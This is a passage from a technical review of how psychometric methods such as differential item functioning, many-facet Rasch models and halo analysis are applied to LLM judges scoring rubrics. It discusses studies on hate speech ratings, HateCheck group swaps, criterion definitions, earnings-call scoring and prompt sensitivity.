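These tests match responses on a total score that includes the suspect criterion. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* (Zwick, 1989) shows that this is justified under the Rasch model, in which every item is equally sensitive to quality, but not in general.

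Other biased criteria in the total cause more trouble because they can make fair criteria look biased. For example, a judge using a five-criterion rubric might never give travel answers credit for citing sources but treat travel and health answers alike on the other four criteria. A travel answer with a total of 3 must have met three of those four, a pass rate of 75%. If 80% of the health answers with a total of 3 got a point for citing sources, the health answers with that total met an average of only 2.2 of the other four, or 55%. The four fair criteria will then seem to favor travel answers, with an average gap of about +2.1 on the delta scale, which ETS would class as large.

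To deal with this, ETS runs a preliminary analysis, removes the questions with high DIF values from the total, and then matches people on the remaining score. In the example, removing "cites sources" would make the other four criteria come out equal. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures in Mantel-Haenszel DIF Analysis*, tested the common assumption that this refinement always gives more accurate results and found that it doesn't always do so.

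The problem is probably worse for rubrics than for school tests, because one bad criterion out of five can change a total much more than one bad question out of 31. If most criteria put travel answers at a disadvantage, the analyst may keep those and remove the fair ones. Briggs notes that when every item is biased against a group, an analyst can't use the total to separate bias from a real difference. This is the same problem as uniform severity. The analyst would then have to match the answers on something outside the rubric, such as an expert's ranking.

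A criterion can show DIF and still be fair. For example, citing sources may matter less in a packing list than in advice about drug interactions. ETS keeps some questions with large DIF if subject experts can justify them, and a developer would have to make a similar decision about a criterion.

### Adding the rater to the model

Rubric scores depend more on the marker than mathematics test scores do, because someone has to decide whether a response meets each criterion. If travel answers pass a citation criterion less often than equally good health answers, the pass rates alone don't show whether the travel answers cite fewer sources or the judge accepts a link to a hospital's website but rejects a link to a hotel's.

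If several raters score the same responses, an analyst can separate the raters from the responses with a *many-facet Rasch model*:

log(p_nijk / p_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

The left side is the log odds that rater j gives response n the score k, rather than the next score down, on item i. θ is the quality of the response, δ the difficulty of the item, α the severity of the rater, and τ the threshold between the two scores. All of them are on the same scale, measured in log odds, or *logits*.

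For example, let θ be 1.5, δ 0.5 and τ 0.2. A rater with a severity of 0 has log odds of 0.8 and picks the higher of the two scores 69% of the time, while a rater with a severity of 0.8 has log odds of 0 and picks it half the time. Model judges can differ in severity much more than trained people do. On four sets of English essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*, two trained people differed in average strictness by about 1% of the score range, while the harshest and most lenient of eleven model judges differed by 15–33%. Using the extremes of eleven judges exaggerates the contrast, but the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much on a matched measure of spread.

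The basic model gives each rater a single severity for all content. To test that assumption, the analyst adds a term for each combination of rater and type of content:

log odds = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k − β_jm

β_jm is the extra severity of rater j on content of type m. If it differs reliably from zero, the rater shows *differential rater functioning* (DRF). A judge with a β of 0.8 on legal memos and 0 on everything else would be as strict as the second rater above, but only with memos. A similar term, μ_ij, shows whether a rater is unusually strict on one item.

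The test depends on disagreement between raters. If every judge is equally strict with legal memos, the model will attribute the low scores to low quality. Rasch models also have no loadings, so a rater who responds only weakly to quality on some items will show poor fit. Researchers in the Rasch tradition take this as a sign of a problem with the items or raters and do not switch to a more flexible model.

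### Nine models and a hate speech questionnaire

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied these methods to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. The models rated social media comments from *Measuring Hate Speech*, a collection of 50,070 comments that 11,143 people had already rated. The questionnaire has ten items, from mild ones, such as whether a comment is disrespectful or insulting to a group, to extreme ones, such as whether it dehumanizes the group or calls for violence or mass killing. One item is whether the comment is hate speech. Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, so a severe rater needs more evidence before calling something hateful.

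Sachdeva and Boudol first fitted the model using only the nine models' ratings of 5,990 comments. The resulting scores put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (rank correlation 0.916). A researcher who only needs to rank comments could therefore get similar results by giving the questionnaire to these models instead of people.

The items did not carry over as well. Respect, attack and insult were spaced about as they were for people, but the three most severe items were much further from the rest of the scale. A comment had to be far more hateful before the models rated it as dehumanizing a group or calling for violence or mass killing. The hate speech item was relatively easier for models to endorse than for people.

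The answer thresholds for these three most severe items also followed no general order. They should rise from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", because each step should require a more hateful comment. When two neighboring thresholds are reversed, the answer between them is not the most likely one at any level of hatefulness, so it does little to distinguish comments.

Agreement statistics did not reveal this reliably. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the models scored 0.758 for violence and 0.723 for dehumanization. They scored only 0.547 for mass killing, which did give some warning. People had similar trouble with these items, and researchers had already merged the five answers on each into two to make the human scale work better.

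Next, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores and the items' difficulties at the values from the human ratings and estimated each model's severity on that scale. All nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. In a wider set of 33 models that rated 70 comments, the more capable models tended to be more severe (r = 0.52), and so closer to people.

Adding a term for each pair of model and item located the differences. Of the 90 terms, 30 were significant at p < 0.1, the threshold for a star in the published chart. About nine would pass that threshold by chance, but a joint test of all 90 gave strong evidence that some differences were real (chi-square 499.6 on 90 degrees of freedom). Every model was more lenient in applying the label "hate speech" than its overall severity predicted, and most were stricter about dehumanization, violence and mass killing.

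Two comments suggest why. One used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of people labeled it dehumanizing to the group, compared with 22% of the models. Another described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models labeled it violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of models labeled it a call for mass killing. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models apply the severe items more literally than people do and apply the general label to almost any negative language near a mention of a group. If so, models and people interpret the items differently, and a single correction for severity would not remove the difference.

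They then ran two DRF tests. The first reversed the order of the questions. Most models became more severe, and the change was significant for the four least capable. GPT-OSS 120B changed the most. Its odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers fell by almost half. The reversed prompt also left out an example that the original used to explain dehumanization, so order may not be the only cause.

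The second test was whether a model's severity depended on the group that a comment targeted. It did for 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group, compared with about 13 expected by chance at the loosest significance level in the chart. All nine models saw hatefulness more readily in comments about Muslims, and most saw it less readily in comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally saw it less readily and the less capable ones more readily.

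Because human ratings set the comments' scores, these terms measure how models differ from people. They cannot show which of the two treats comments about Muslims differently from other comments. The human raters may have had blind spots, and a model without those blind spots would show DRF on this test.

### The same sentence about different groups

Another design needs no human scores because it keeps the text the same and changes only the group it names. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) uses HateCheck, a published set of test sentences for hate speech detectors. In HateCheck, 421 templates (325 hateful and 96 not) appear in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Four models from Chinese developers labeled every sentence as hateful or not and gave a short reason.

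All four did very well by the usual standard, *balanced accuracy*, which averages the success rates on hateful and harmless sentences. Their scores were between 0.953 and 0.966. To look for differences between groups, Wang and Song took the miss rate for women on each hateful template and subtracted the average miss rate for the other six groups. They then averaged these differences over the templates.

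| Model | Balanced accuracy | Extra misses for women, in percentage points (95% interval) | Missed templates where the stated reason shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 22 of 30 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 9 of 16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | 4 of 6 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | 0 of 2 |

Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or almost 10%. Its number of extra misses implies that it missed about 1.5% of the same sentences when they were about other groups. A researcher using Hy4 to compare how much abuse different groups receive would undercount abuse of women, and the overall accuracy would not show this.

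The same comparison removed most of another apparent bias. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only templates shared by all groups, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points (interval 0.2 to 7.8). Eight of the 13 false alarms involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Most of the raw gap was therefore impact, caused by differences in the mix of sentences for each group.

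Swapping one word matches the sentences better than any total score could, but it still assumes that they are equally hateful, and some may not be. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to an individual, while "that trans person" draws attention to their identity, so a threat against "that woman" could reasonably seem more personal. This can't explain all of the misses, because Hy4 also missed a sentence that called women in general sickening, and its errors were spread over 13 of HateCheck's categories.

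### How much a stated reason proves

The last column of the table is the most direct evidence that the meaning of "hate speech" changed with the group. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech because it targeted them as a group. Wang and Song counted a template as a shift when the reason given for a miss was that the remark was personal or did not target a group, while the reason given for at least one correct verdict on the same template was protected status. On the templates where the three other models in the table, excluding MiniMax, missed sentences about women, they described the remark as personal in 56–73% of the misses and in at most 7% of the correct verdicts.

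Part of this contrast follows from the verdicts. A model that has answered "not hateful" has to explain why not, and the obvious way is to deny that the sentence targets a group. The prompt listed the label before the reason, so the written reason could justify a choice the model had already made. Some of the models may have reasoned before answering, however, because Wang and Song left the reasoning setting at each provider's default. Wang and Song claim only that the reasons are the criteria the models state, not that they describe what happens inside the models.

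The models didn't apply the stated criterion consistently either. All four mislabeled the same 26 sentences, when chance would have produced about three such cases. They called 24 of these hate speech, although HateCheck labels them as not hateful because they abuse an individual or a group without protected status (for example, "You are human garbage"). A model that really excluded personal attacks from hate speech would have labeled them as not hateful.

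Wang and Song also added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex among the protected characteristics, so it should have helped if the models were just unsure whether women counted as a protected group. Hy4's extra misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. The interval for DeepSeek's change ranges from a 4.1-point reduction to a 0.5-point increase, so the definition may have closed most of the gap or had no effect. For Hy4, even the largest reduction in the interval (3.7 points) would leave more than half of the gap.

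The definition had a clearer effect on immigrants, whom it doesn't mention. Hy4's extra misses for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It missed 13 sentences that it had caught before, and its stated reason was that immigrants were not on the list. This is much better evidence that a stated reason reflects the rule in use, because Wang and Song changed what the reason refers to and the verdict changed with it.

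A developer could test a rubric judge in the same way. Suppose the judge takes a point off a condolence letter's completeness score and explains that the letter leaves too much unsaid. The developer could make the letter warmer without adding any information. If the completeness score rises, the judge was scoring warmth, even though its explanation was about missing content.

### From one task to several

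Researchers also use many-facet Rasch models on rubrics with several broad dimensions, such as those for marking essays. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied them to 1,600 news summaries from SummEval. Eight people had scored the summaries for coherence, consistency (whether the source article supports the summary's claims), fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues had 17 open-weight language models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, score the same summaries. They fitted one Rasch model to the people's scores and another to the language models' scores, each with a separate severity for every dimension.

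The two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.371, which rose to 0.688 when Cong and colleagues compared only the three expert raters with the seven largest models. Their main comparison between dimensions used the error left after a statistical model had accounted for summary quality and the severity of raters and dimensions. They called a summary "hard" on a dimension if its scores were further from the statistical model's predictions than the median. On consistency, 74.7% of the summaries were hard for the models and 50.8% for the people. On coherence the pattern reversed, with 34.8% hard for the models and 57.3% for the people. Fluency and relevance showed little difference.

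This could mean that models struggle to check facts, as Cong and colleagues suggest, but it could also result from their Rasch model, which gives each summary a single quality for all four dimensions. If a summary is well written but false, a careful rater will score it high on fluency and low on consistency, and the low score will count as error. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that large errors may reflect structure that the Rasch model leaves out. The result shows that consistency scores fit the common pattern less well for models than for people, but it doesn't show that models understand "consistency" differently. The program also forced the thresholds into ascending order, so it could not have found disordered thresholds like those in the hate speech ratings.

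Each of the three studies covers only one task. Sachdeva and Boudol, and Wang and Song, varied the texts but always asked about hate speech, while Cong and colleagues compared dimensions on only news summaries. The studies show how to run the tests on model judges. They also show that a judge's severity, and perhaps how it interprets a term, can depend on content. They don't show whether "completeness" means something different for a legal memo than for a condolence letter.

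An exploratory analysis in *LLM Judges as Raters* comes closer to a test between tasks. It compared how severe eleven judges were on Brazilian exam essays and on the English essays. The judges' severity shifted by between −0.84 and +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores, and the analysis flagged five judges for DRF.

These shifts can't be attributed to essay type alone, because the two sets also differ in language, scoring scale, student population and rubric. In a test of the rubric's effect, the judges rescored some of the Brazilian essays, giving one overall score instead of five separate ones. That change alone moved their severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations, almost as much as the move between the two sets of essays. The comparison also treats human scores as a fixed reference in both sets. Two trained raters scored each English essay, but the Brazilian scores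 came from online correction services that did not record who the raters were, so some of the apparent change in the judges may be a difference between the human raters.

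## How the names and definitions of dimensions are understood

Statistical tests can show that a dimension works differently on two tasks without showing why. One possible cause is that the raters had different definitions, which anyone can check by reading their instructions. Researchers in *natural language generation*, the field that builds systems to produce text, have checked two decades of human ratings this way and found that a name such as "fluency" is a poor guide to what the raters scored.

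### One name for many qualities

In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) collected the papers with human evaluations from the field's main specialist conferences between 2000 and 2019. The 165 papers contained 478 evaluations of single qualities, under 204 different names. After comparing the definitions and the questions raters were asked, Howcroft and colleagues concluded that the papers had measured only 71 distinct qualities.

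Papers have used "fluency" for 15 different qualities or combinations of qualities, including grammar, readability and how human the text seemed. "Readability" covered ten and "coherence" eight. In some papers "coherent" meant that the text was in a sensible order, and in others it meant that the text was fluent and grammatical. Researchers also use different names for the same quality. According to *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), one team defined "fluent" as grammatical correctness and another defined "readability" as grammaticality.

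These counts are approximate because 279 of the 478 evaluations came with no definition and 311 with no question to raters. In a trial before the final round of sorting, nine researchers independently matched the criteria in ten papers to the standard list. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.12, and even the five who agreed best reached only 0.25. Another team might well have counted 60 or 90 qualities. But the low agreement supports the main finding, since specialists who spent almost half an hour on each paper often could not tell what its raters had scored.

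### Attempts at standard definitions

The most developed remedy is QCET, a catalog of standard names and definitions. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*, derived its 114 criteria from 933 published evaluations. To find the right criterion, a researcher works down a tree. The top branches sort criteria by what raters compare the text with: nothing, the input, a model answer, or something outside the system, such as a user's success at a task. Lower branches separate errors that raters can count from qualities with no clear maximum, and separate form from content.

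In *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) classify one experiment's "naturalness" criterion as native speaker likeness, because its raters answered the question "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?" Naturalness also depends on the situation. For example, a native speaker might ask whether your bank account is overdrawn, but the question would be unnatural if they were explaining a recipe.

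QCET makes it easier to see whether two evaluations measured the same quality, but it doesn't make scores comparable across tasks. Its definitions avoid terms that belong to other criteria, so it defines a more fluent system as one that "produces more fluent output", and raters must still decide what that means. Belz and colleagues expect that two good evaluations of the same criterion will usually agree on which of two systems is better when the task and data are the same, but they don't claim that a 4 for fluency on one task equals a 4 on another.

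Researchers show little sign so far of having adopted standard definitions. Four years after the list of 71 criteria appeared, Belz, Mille and colleagues reported in *QCET* that names and definitions still varied widely, and conceded that the list had been unwieldy. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used QCET, plus six categories of their own, to classify the criteria in 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025, and again found a lack of standardization. Most of those papers are older than the 2025 version of QCET, so it is too early to say that QCET has failed. The survey could also have missed some differences in meaning, because the language models that classified the criteria were given only their names. If two papers used "fluency" in different senses, the survey would have counted both as the same criterion.

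A more modest proposal is for researchers to keep their own names for criteria but record exactly what they measured. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) provides a form for this. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a paper on whether rewritten legal sentences keep their meaning, includes a completed datasheet. In the datasheet, the criterion is named "legal meaning", but raters are asked for the text's "legal accuracy level" from 1 to 10. With both recorded, readers can see the difference and decide whether it matters.

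### One definition on different tasks

Even a careful definition may not fit every task. In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), coherence in dialogue "reflects local flow and response relevance", but in summarization it "requires document-level structure and logical progression". A chatbot's reply that ignores the question would therefore lose points for coherence. SummEval's news summaries have a separate relevance score, so a well-organized summary of the wrong facts could still score high for coherence.

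The meaning of relevance also changes with the task. Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra (2020), in *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems*, write that a translation "should contain all the information in the source text", while a summary should "concisely represent the most important/relevant information". Leaving out most of a ten-page report is necessary in a summary but a failure in a translation. Defining relevance as "contains what the task calls for" would cover both, but raters would still have to decide what each task needs, as with completeness.

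### Seven models with the same instructions

In the survey by Yang and colleagues, 46% of the 2025 papers used model judges and 43% used human ratings. The median correlation between model and human ratings was around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence, but moderately high for overall quality. The low correlations could be because judges and people worked from different definitions, because judges mix up dimensions, or because modern systems write so fluently that little variation is left to correlate.

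In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models, each from a different developer, score 1,946 earnings calls from 2024, in which managers of large American companies answered analysts' questions. They removed differences in definition by giving every model the same text, definition and scale for each of thirteen measures, such as sentiment, political risk and integrity. The rank correlation between two models averaged only 0.52.

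To find out where the differences came from, Boustanifar and Mansouri split each score into parts:

score = overall average + call + model + remainder

The call part is how high the models as a group scored that call. The model part is how high one model scored calls in general, which corresponds to a rater's severity. The remainder is what was specific to one model's score for one call, including random error and differences in interpretation. On average, the call part accounted for 34% of the variance, the model part for 33% and the remainder for 32%. Correcting for severity would remove the model part but leave a remainder almost as large as the part the models agreed on.

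The averages hide large differences between measures:

| Measure | Mean rank correlation between models | Variance common to all models | Reliability of seven-model average for ranking calls | Reliability of seven-model average for score levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 74% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Integrity | 0.32 | 13% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Specificity ratio | 0.23 | 4% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

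Averaging the seven models' scores gave a reliability of at least 0.80 on ten of the thirteen measures for ranking calls, but on only five for the absolute scores. A panel of judges could therefore be reliable enough to rank responses, although its average score would still depend on which models it included.

Some of the disagreement was clearly about meaning. In a call by the retailer Best Buy, managers discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model gave the call 0.75 for political risk and cited the tariffs. Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned the tariffs but gave the call 0.00, because it did not classify them as a significant political risk. Over the whole sample, Qwen and Anthropic's model each gave more than 99% of calls exactly zero for political risk, while the other five models gave 12–42% of calls a score above zero. The instructions called for a zero if there was no explicit reference to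 political risk, and the models seem to have applied different standards for what counts as such a reference.

The specificity ratio was meant to leave no room for interpretation. The models had to count names, dates, amounts of money and four other kinds of detail, then divide by the number of words. They agreed less on this ratio than on anything else, largely because they miscounted the words. Their word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice that number. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the true word counts, the average correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.47. The models still differed in the details they counted, with a median of 12 per call for OpenAI's model and 100 for Google's.

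The calls may have been ambiguous, in which case careful people would have disagreed too. Boustanifar and Mansouri checked for this in financial markets, but analysts did not disagree more, and trading was not more volatile, after the calls that divided the models. This is only indirect evidence, since analysts have much more information than one transcript. The seven models were also inexpensive ones available in November 2025, and newer frontier models disagreed less, although a substantial gap remained.

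### Testing whether a scale survives rewording

A single judge may also change its scores when the wording of its instructions changes slightly. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested this with a *graded response model*, which gives the probability that a response receives a score of at least k:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b_k)))

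θ is the quality of the response, and b_k is the threshold for a score of k, the quality at which the judge gives at least that score half the time. The *discrimination* a is how sharply the probability rises around the threshold. It plays the role of a loading. Each wording of the prompt has its own a and thresholds, but a response has the same θ under every wording.

Suppose a is 2 and the threshold for a 4 is 0.5. A response with a quality of 1 then has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4. If a new wording raises the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50% for the same response.

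Choi and colleagues compared each original prompt with three variants, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. They didn't test whole-sentence paraphrases, which they regard as new instruments. For each version, they grouped the responses by score and calculated how much θ varied within the groups. They then divided the standard deviation of this figure across the four versions by its mean, and treated a result below 0.1 as consistent. They also required a reliability of at least 0.7.

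None of the seven judges met both standards on every dimension. On SummEval, GPT-4o scored 0.05 or 0.06 for relevance, consistency and fluency but 0.29 for coherence. The smaller GPT-4o-mini was steady on relevance (0.04) and coherence (0.06), but not on fluency (0.60) or consistency (0.92). A developer who tested a judge's prompt on one dimension would therefore learn little about the others. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may be steadier.

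The measure can also miss a change in severity, because it tests whether a judge sorts responses equally finely under each wording. If a synonym made a judge give every response exactly one point less, each group would contain the same responses as before, and the result would be a perfect 0. The thresholds would show such a change, but Choi and colleagues avoided comparing them between judges because some judges never use parts of the scale.

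More detailed instructions generally made the scores steadier. On the naturalness of chat replies, GPT-4o's figure fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a detailed prompt, and to 0.01 when the model also reasoned step by step. But GPT-4o-mini became less steady on all five dimensions when Choi and colleagues added step-by-step reasoning to the detailed prompt. Detailed instructions also did little for reliability, so the judges became less sensitive to wording but not much better at telling good replies from bad ones.

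### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a criterion's wording affects verdicts regardless of the response. They trained a small classifier to predict a judge's pass or fail verdicts from the criterion's text, without showing it the response or the conversation. The criteria came from HealthBench, where clinicians write criteria for individual medical conversations, and from ResearchRubrics, a similar benchmark for research questions. The classifier did better than chance on both, scoring above 0.5 and sometimes above 0.8 on standard measures, even after corrections for the unequal numbers of passes and fails.

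This doesn't show that the judge was biased, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Even a perfect judge would fail more answers on "gives the exact starting dose" than on "is polite", and a classifier could learn this from the wording of the criteria alone.

Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and ran two further tests to address it. In the first, they had a model write one answer that met a criterion and one that violated it, then gave both to the judge. The verdicts differed in the expected direction in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, they kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion, which should have reversed the verdict. The verdict reversed for 16.8% of the answers written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another.

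These poor results may not apply to current judges, because the judge tested was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Another small model wrote the contrasting answers and reversed criteria, and although people checked their quality, some pairs may not have been true opposites. The reversal tests are still useful because, unlike the classifier, they can distinguish a judge that ignores the response from a criterion that is just hard to meet.

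### Whether clearer wording helps

If judges disagree because a rubric is vague, rewriting the vague parts should help. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a way to find and rewrite those parts without new human ratings. They split each rubric into short clauses and had five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge a sample of texts against every clause. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses that had caused the most disagreement, using the disputed texts and the judges' reasons. Where possible, Han and Kim added examples to the rewritten clauses, pairing a text that all five judges had passed with one that all five had failed.

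Any rewriting might improve agreement, so Han and Kim also made a control rubric, in which the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and tested the rubrics on SummEval, HealthBench and USR, a collection of rated chat replies. They measured agreement among judges with Krippendorff's alpha. They measured agreement with people with a rank correlation, except on HealthBench, where they measured how well the verdicts matched those of physicians. The table gives the changes in agreement, with 95% intervals.

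| Texts | Among judges, compared with original rubric | Among judges, compared with control | With people, compared with original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

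After correction for nine comparisons, only the two gains in agreement among judges on SummEval were statistically significant. Rewriting the disputed clauses, but not other clauses, made the judges agree more with each other about news summaries. It did not make them agree more with the human experts. On all three sets of texts, agreement with people was slightly lower with the disputed clauses rewritten than with the control, though these differences could be due to chance.

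This is probably because the procedure included no information about what people meant by the rubric. The disputed texts, the reasons and the examples all came from the judges, so the new wording could settle their disagreements in favor of a reading that the human raters did not share. The experiment is therefore evidence against clarifying a rubric without human input, but it doesn't show that clearer wording is useless in general.

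Other studies have had more success. According to Han and Kim's summary, Huynh and colleagues found that representative examples, added context and a separate request for each criterion tended to bring judges' scores closer to people's on essay scoring and instruction-following, while more complex rubrics tended to move them further apart. ResearchRubrics also reported gains from concrete examples, but losses when a language model expanded the criteria. Siro and colleagues found that sample outputs with scores slightly improved reliability on dialogue but had little or inconsistent benefit on summaries. Examples may help most when people have scored them, because they then show the judge where people draw the line between a 3 and a 4, whereas Han and Kim's examples could only show where the judges already drew it.

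## Whether raters keep the dimensions apart

Scored examples help only if the judge scores the dimension they illustrate rather than the whole response. A rater who likes a legal memo overall may give it a 4 for completeness, coherence and style without considering each separately. Psychologists call this the *halo effect*, and Edward Thorndike documented it in human raters in 1920.

If a rater's overall impression determines the score on every dimension, and this happens on every task, then completeness scores for memos and letters really show how much the rater liked them. If it happens only with letters, configural invariance fails, because the scores group together differently on the two tasks. A developer therefore needs to know whether raters score the dimensions separately before comparing any one of them between tasks.

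A small extension of the factor model shows what halo does to a score:

score = λq + hG + ε

Here q is the quality the dimension is supposed to measure, G is the rater's general impression, and h is how strongly that impression affects the score. Suppose λ is 0.8 on both tasks, but h is 0.2 on memos and 0.6 on letters. A charming opening sentence that adds no information but raises G by one unit would add 0.2 points to a memo's completeness score and 0.6 points to a letter's.

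Researchers look for halo by correlating the scores on different dimensions, or by editing a response to change only one quality and checking whether the other scores move. If two qualities and the general impression in the example were unrelated and equally variable, and there were no random error, the scores for the two qualities would still have a correlation of 0.06 on memos and 0.36 on letters, all of it due to halo. Scores lack discriminant validity when they are more strongly correlated than the qualities they are meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues describe model judges' tendency to mix up fluency and relevance in these terms.

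### Five dimensions that nearly move as one

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from a website where people compare chatbots. A judge model compares a model's answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considers how much each should count for that question, and gives an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B as judges.

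Averaged over the judges, the rank correlation between most pairs of dimensions was above 0.93. The exceptions were pairs that included conciseness. Under the same assumptions as in the example, a correlation of 0.93 would require the general impression to have about 3.6 times as much influence on a score as the quality being scored.

But good answers may really be good on every dimension. The models in this comparison ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 whose answers were probably wrong, incomplete and badly written. If the true correlation between two qualities were 0.9, a general impression with only 0.65 times the influence of the quality itself would raise the correlation between their ratings to 0.93. The rubric's dimensions also partly overlap, because its definition of correctness includes following the prompt's instructions on style and formatting. An answer in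 the wrong style should therefore lose marks on two dimensions.

Feuer and colleagues also tested whether the overall verdict followed from the dimension scores, using a regression:

verdict = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + … + β₅ × style + ε

Feuer and colleagues added squares and products of the dimension scores in case their relationship to the verdicts wasn't linear. Even so, the dimensions left 26% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, 45% in GPT-3.5 Turbo's, 52–61% in QwQ's and 71–90% in DeepSeek's. They conclude that the judges didn't follow their own rubric.

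This is probably too harsh, because the instructions told the judge to reconsider the weights for each task. A judge that followed them might decide a physics question mainly on correctness and a limerick mainly on style, but a regression with one fixed set of weights would count much of that difference as unexplained. DeepSeek also failed to return a readable score in about 13% and 17% of cases in the two settings with the highest unexplained variance, and the software recorded these failures as ties. GPT-4o-mini failed in fewer than one case in a thousand.

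The two findings are also hard to reconcile. If a general impression drove all the dimension scores for each answer, it should have driven the overall verdict too, and the regression should have fitted well. The reason may be that the correlations compare models' average scores while the regression uses single judgments, though Feuer and colleagues do not specify the unit for the correlations. Averaging reduces random error but preserves differences between models, some of which are better at nearly everything. Consistent with this, when they converted the judgments into ratings of whole models, the dimension ratings explained 99.8% of the variance in the overall rating. All four judges are well behind current models, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

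### Why a reliability coefficient doesn't settle it

Feuer and colleagues also calculated Cronbach's alpha for each dimension. Alpha measures *internal consistency*, or how much a set of items, here the benchmark's questions, agree in separating better from worse. Alpha was about 0.90 or higher for correctness, completeness and style, which might suggest that the judges at least measured something well on each.

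*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why such a figure isn't a property of the judge. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten criteria, so the correct verdict on every criterion was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them and returned usable verdicts for 180. KR-20, the version of alpha for yes-or-no items, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so even a judge that made no mistakes would have had a similarly mediocre score.

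The reason is clear from a simplified version of the formula:

reliability = Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r)

Zhu assembled the answers so that meeting one criterion barely predicted meeting another. With ten criteria (K = 10) and an average correlation between them of r = 0.098, KR-20 is 0.52 whoever does the judging. In Zhu's simulations, which used the judge's actual error rate of 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in overall quality.

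Halo can raise the coefficient. If a judge marks every criterion as met in an answer it favors, the formula counts the repeated errors as a real difference between answers. Haiku's errors clustered within answers and questions, and its KR-20 was 0.522, compared with an average of 0.470 when Zhu scattered errors at random at the same rates.

This critique applies to Feuer and colleagues' alphas but not their correlations between dimensions. Zhu accepts that using the same benchmark for all four judges makes the alphas comparable, but a judge with a higher alpha isn't necessarily more accurate. Almost any judge that could tell GPT-4 from OPT-125M would probably have had a high alpha.

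Low correlations can mislead too. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), five model judges scored 86 pieces of work by teams of AI agents on six dimensions. Correlations between the panel's average scores on these dimensions ranged from −0.16 to 0.21, which seems to be the opposite of halo. But even structure, coherence and conciseness, which the rubric treats as three aspects of clear writing, correlated at only 0.07 to 0.21 with each other. With 86 observations, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.21 to be distinguishable from zero. The judges may have kept the dimensions apart, the work may have varied too little, or the scores may have been mostly noise.

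### Separating halo from real quality

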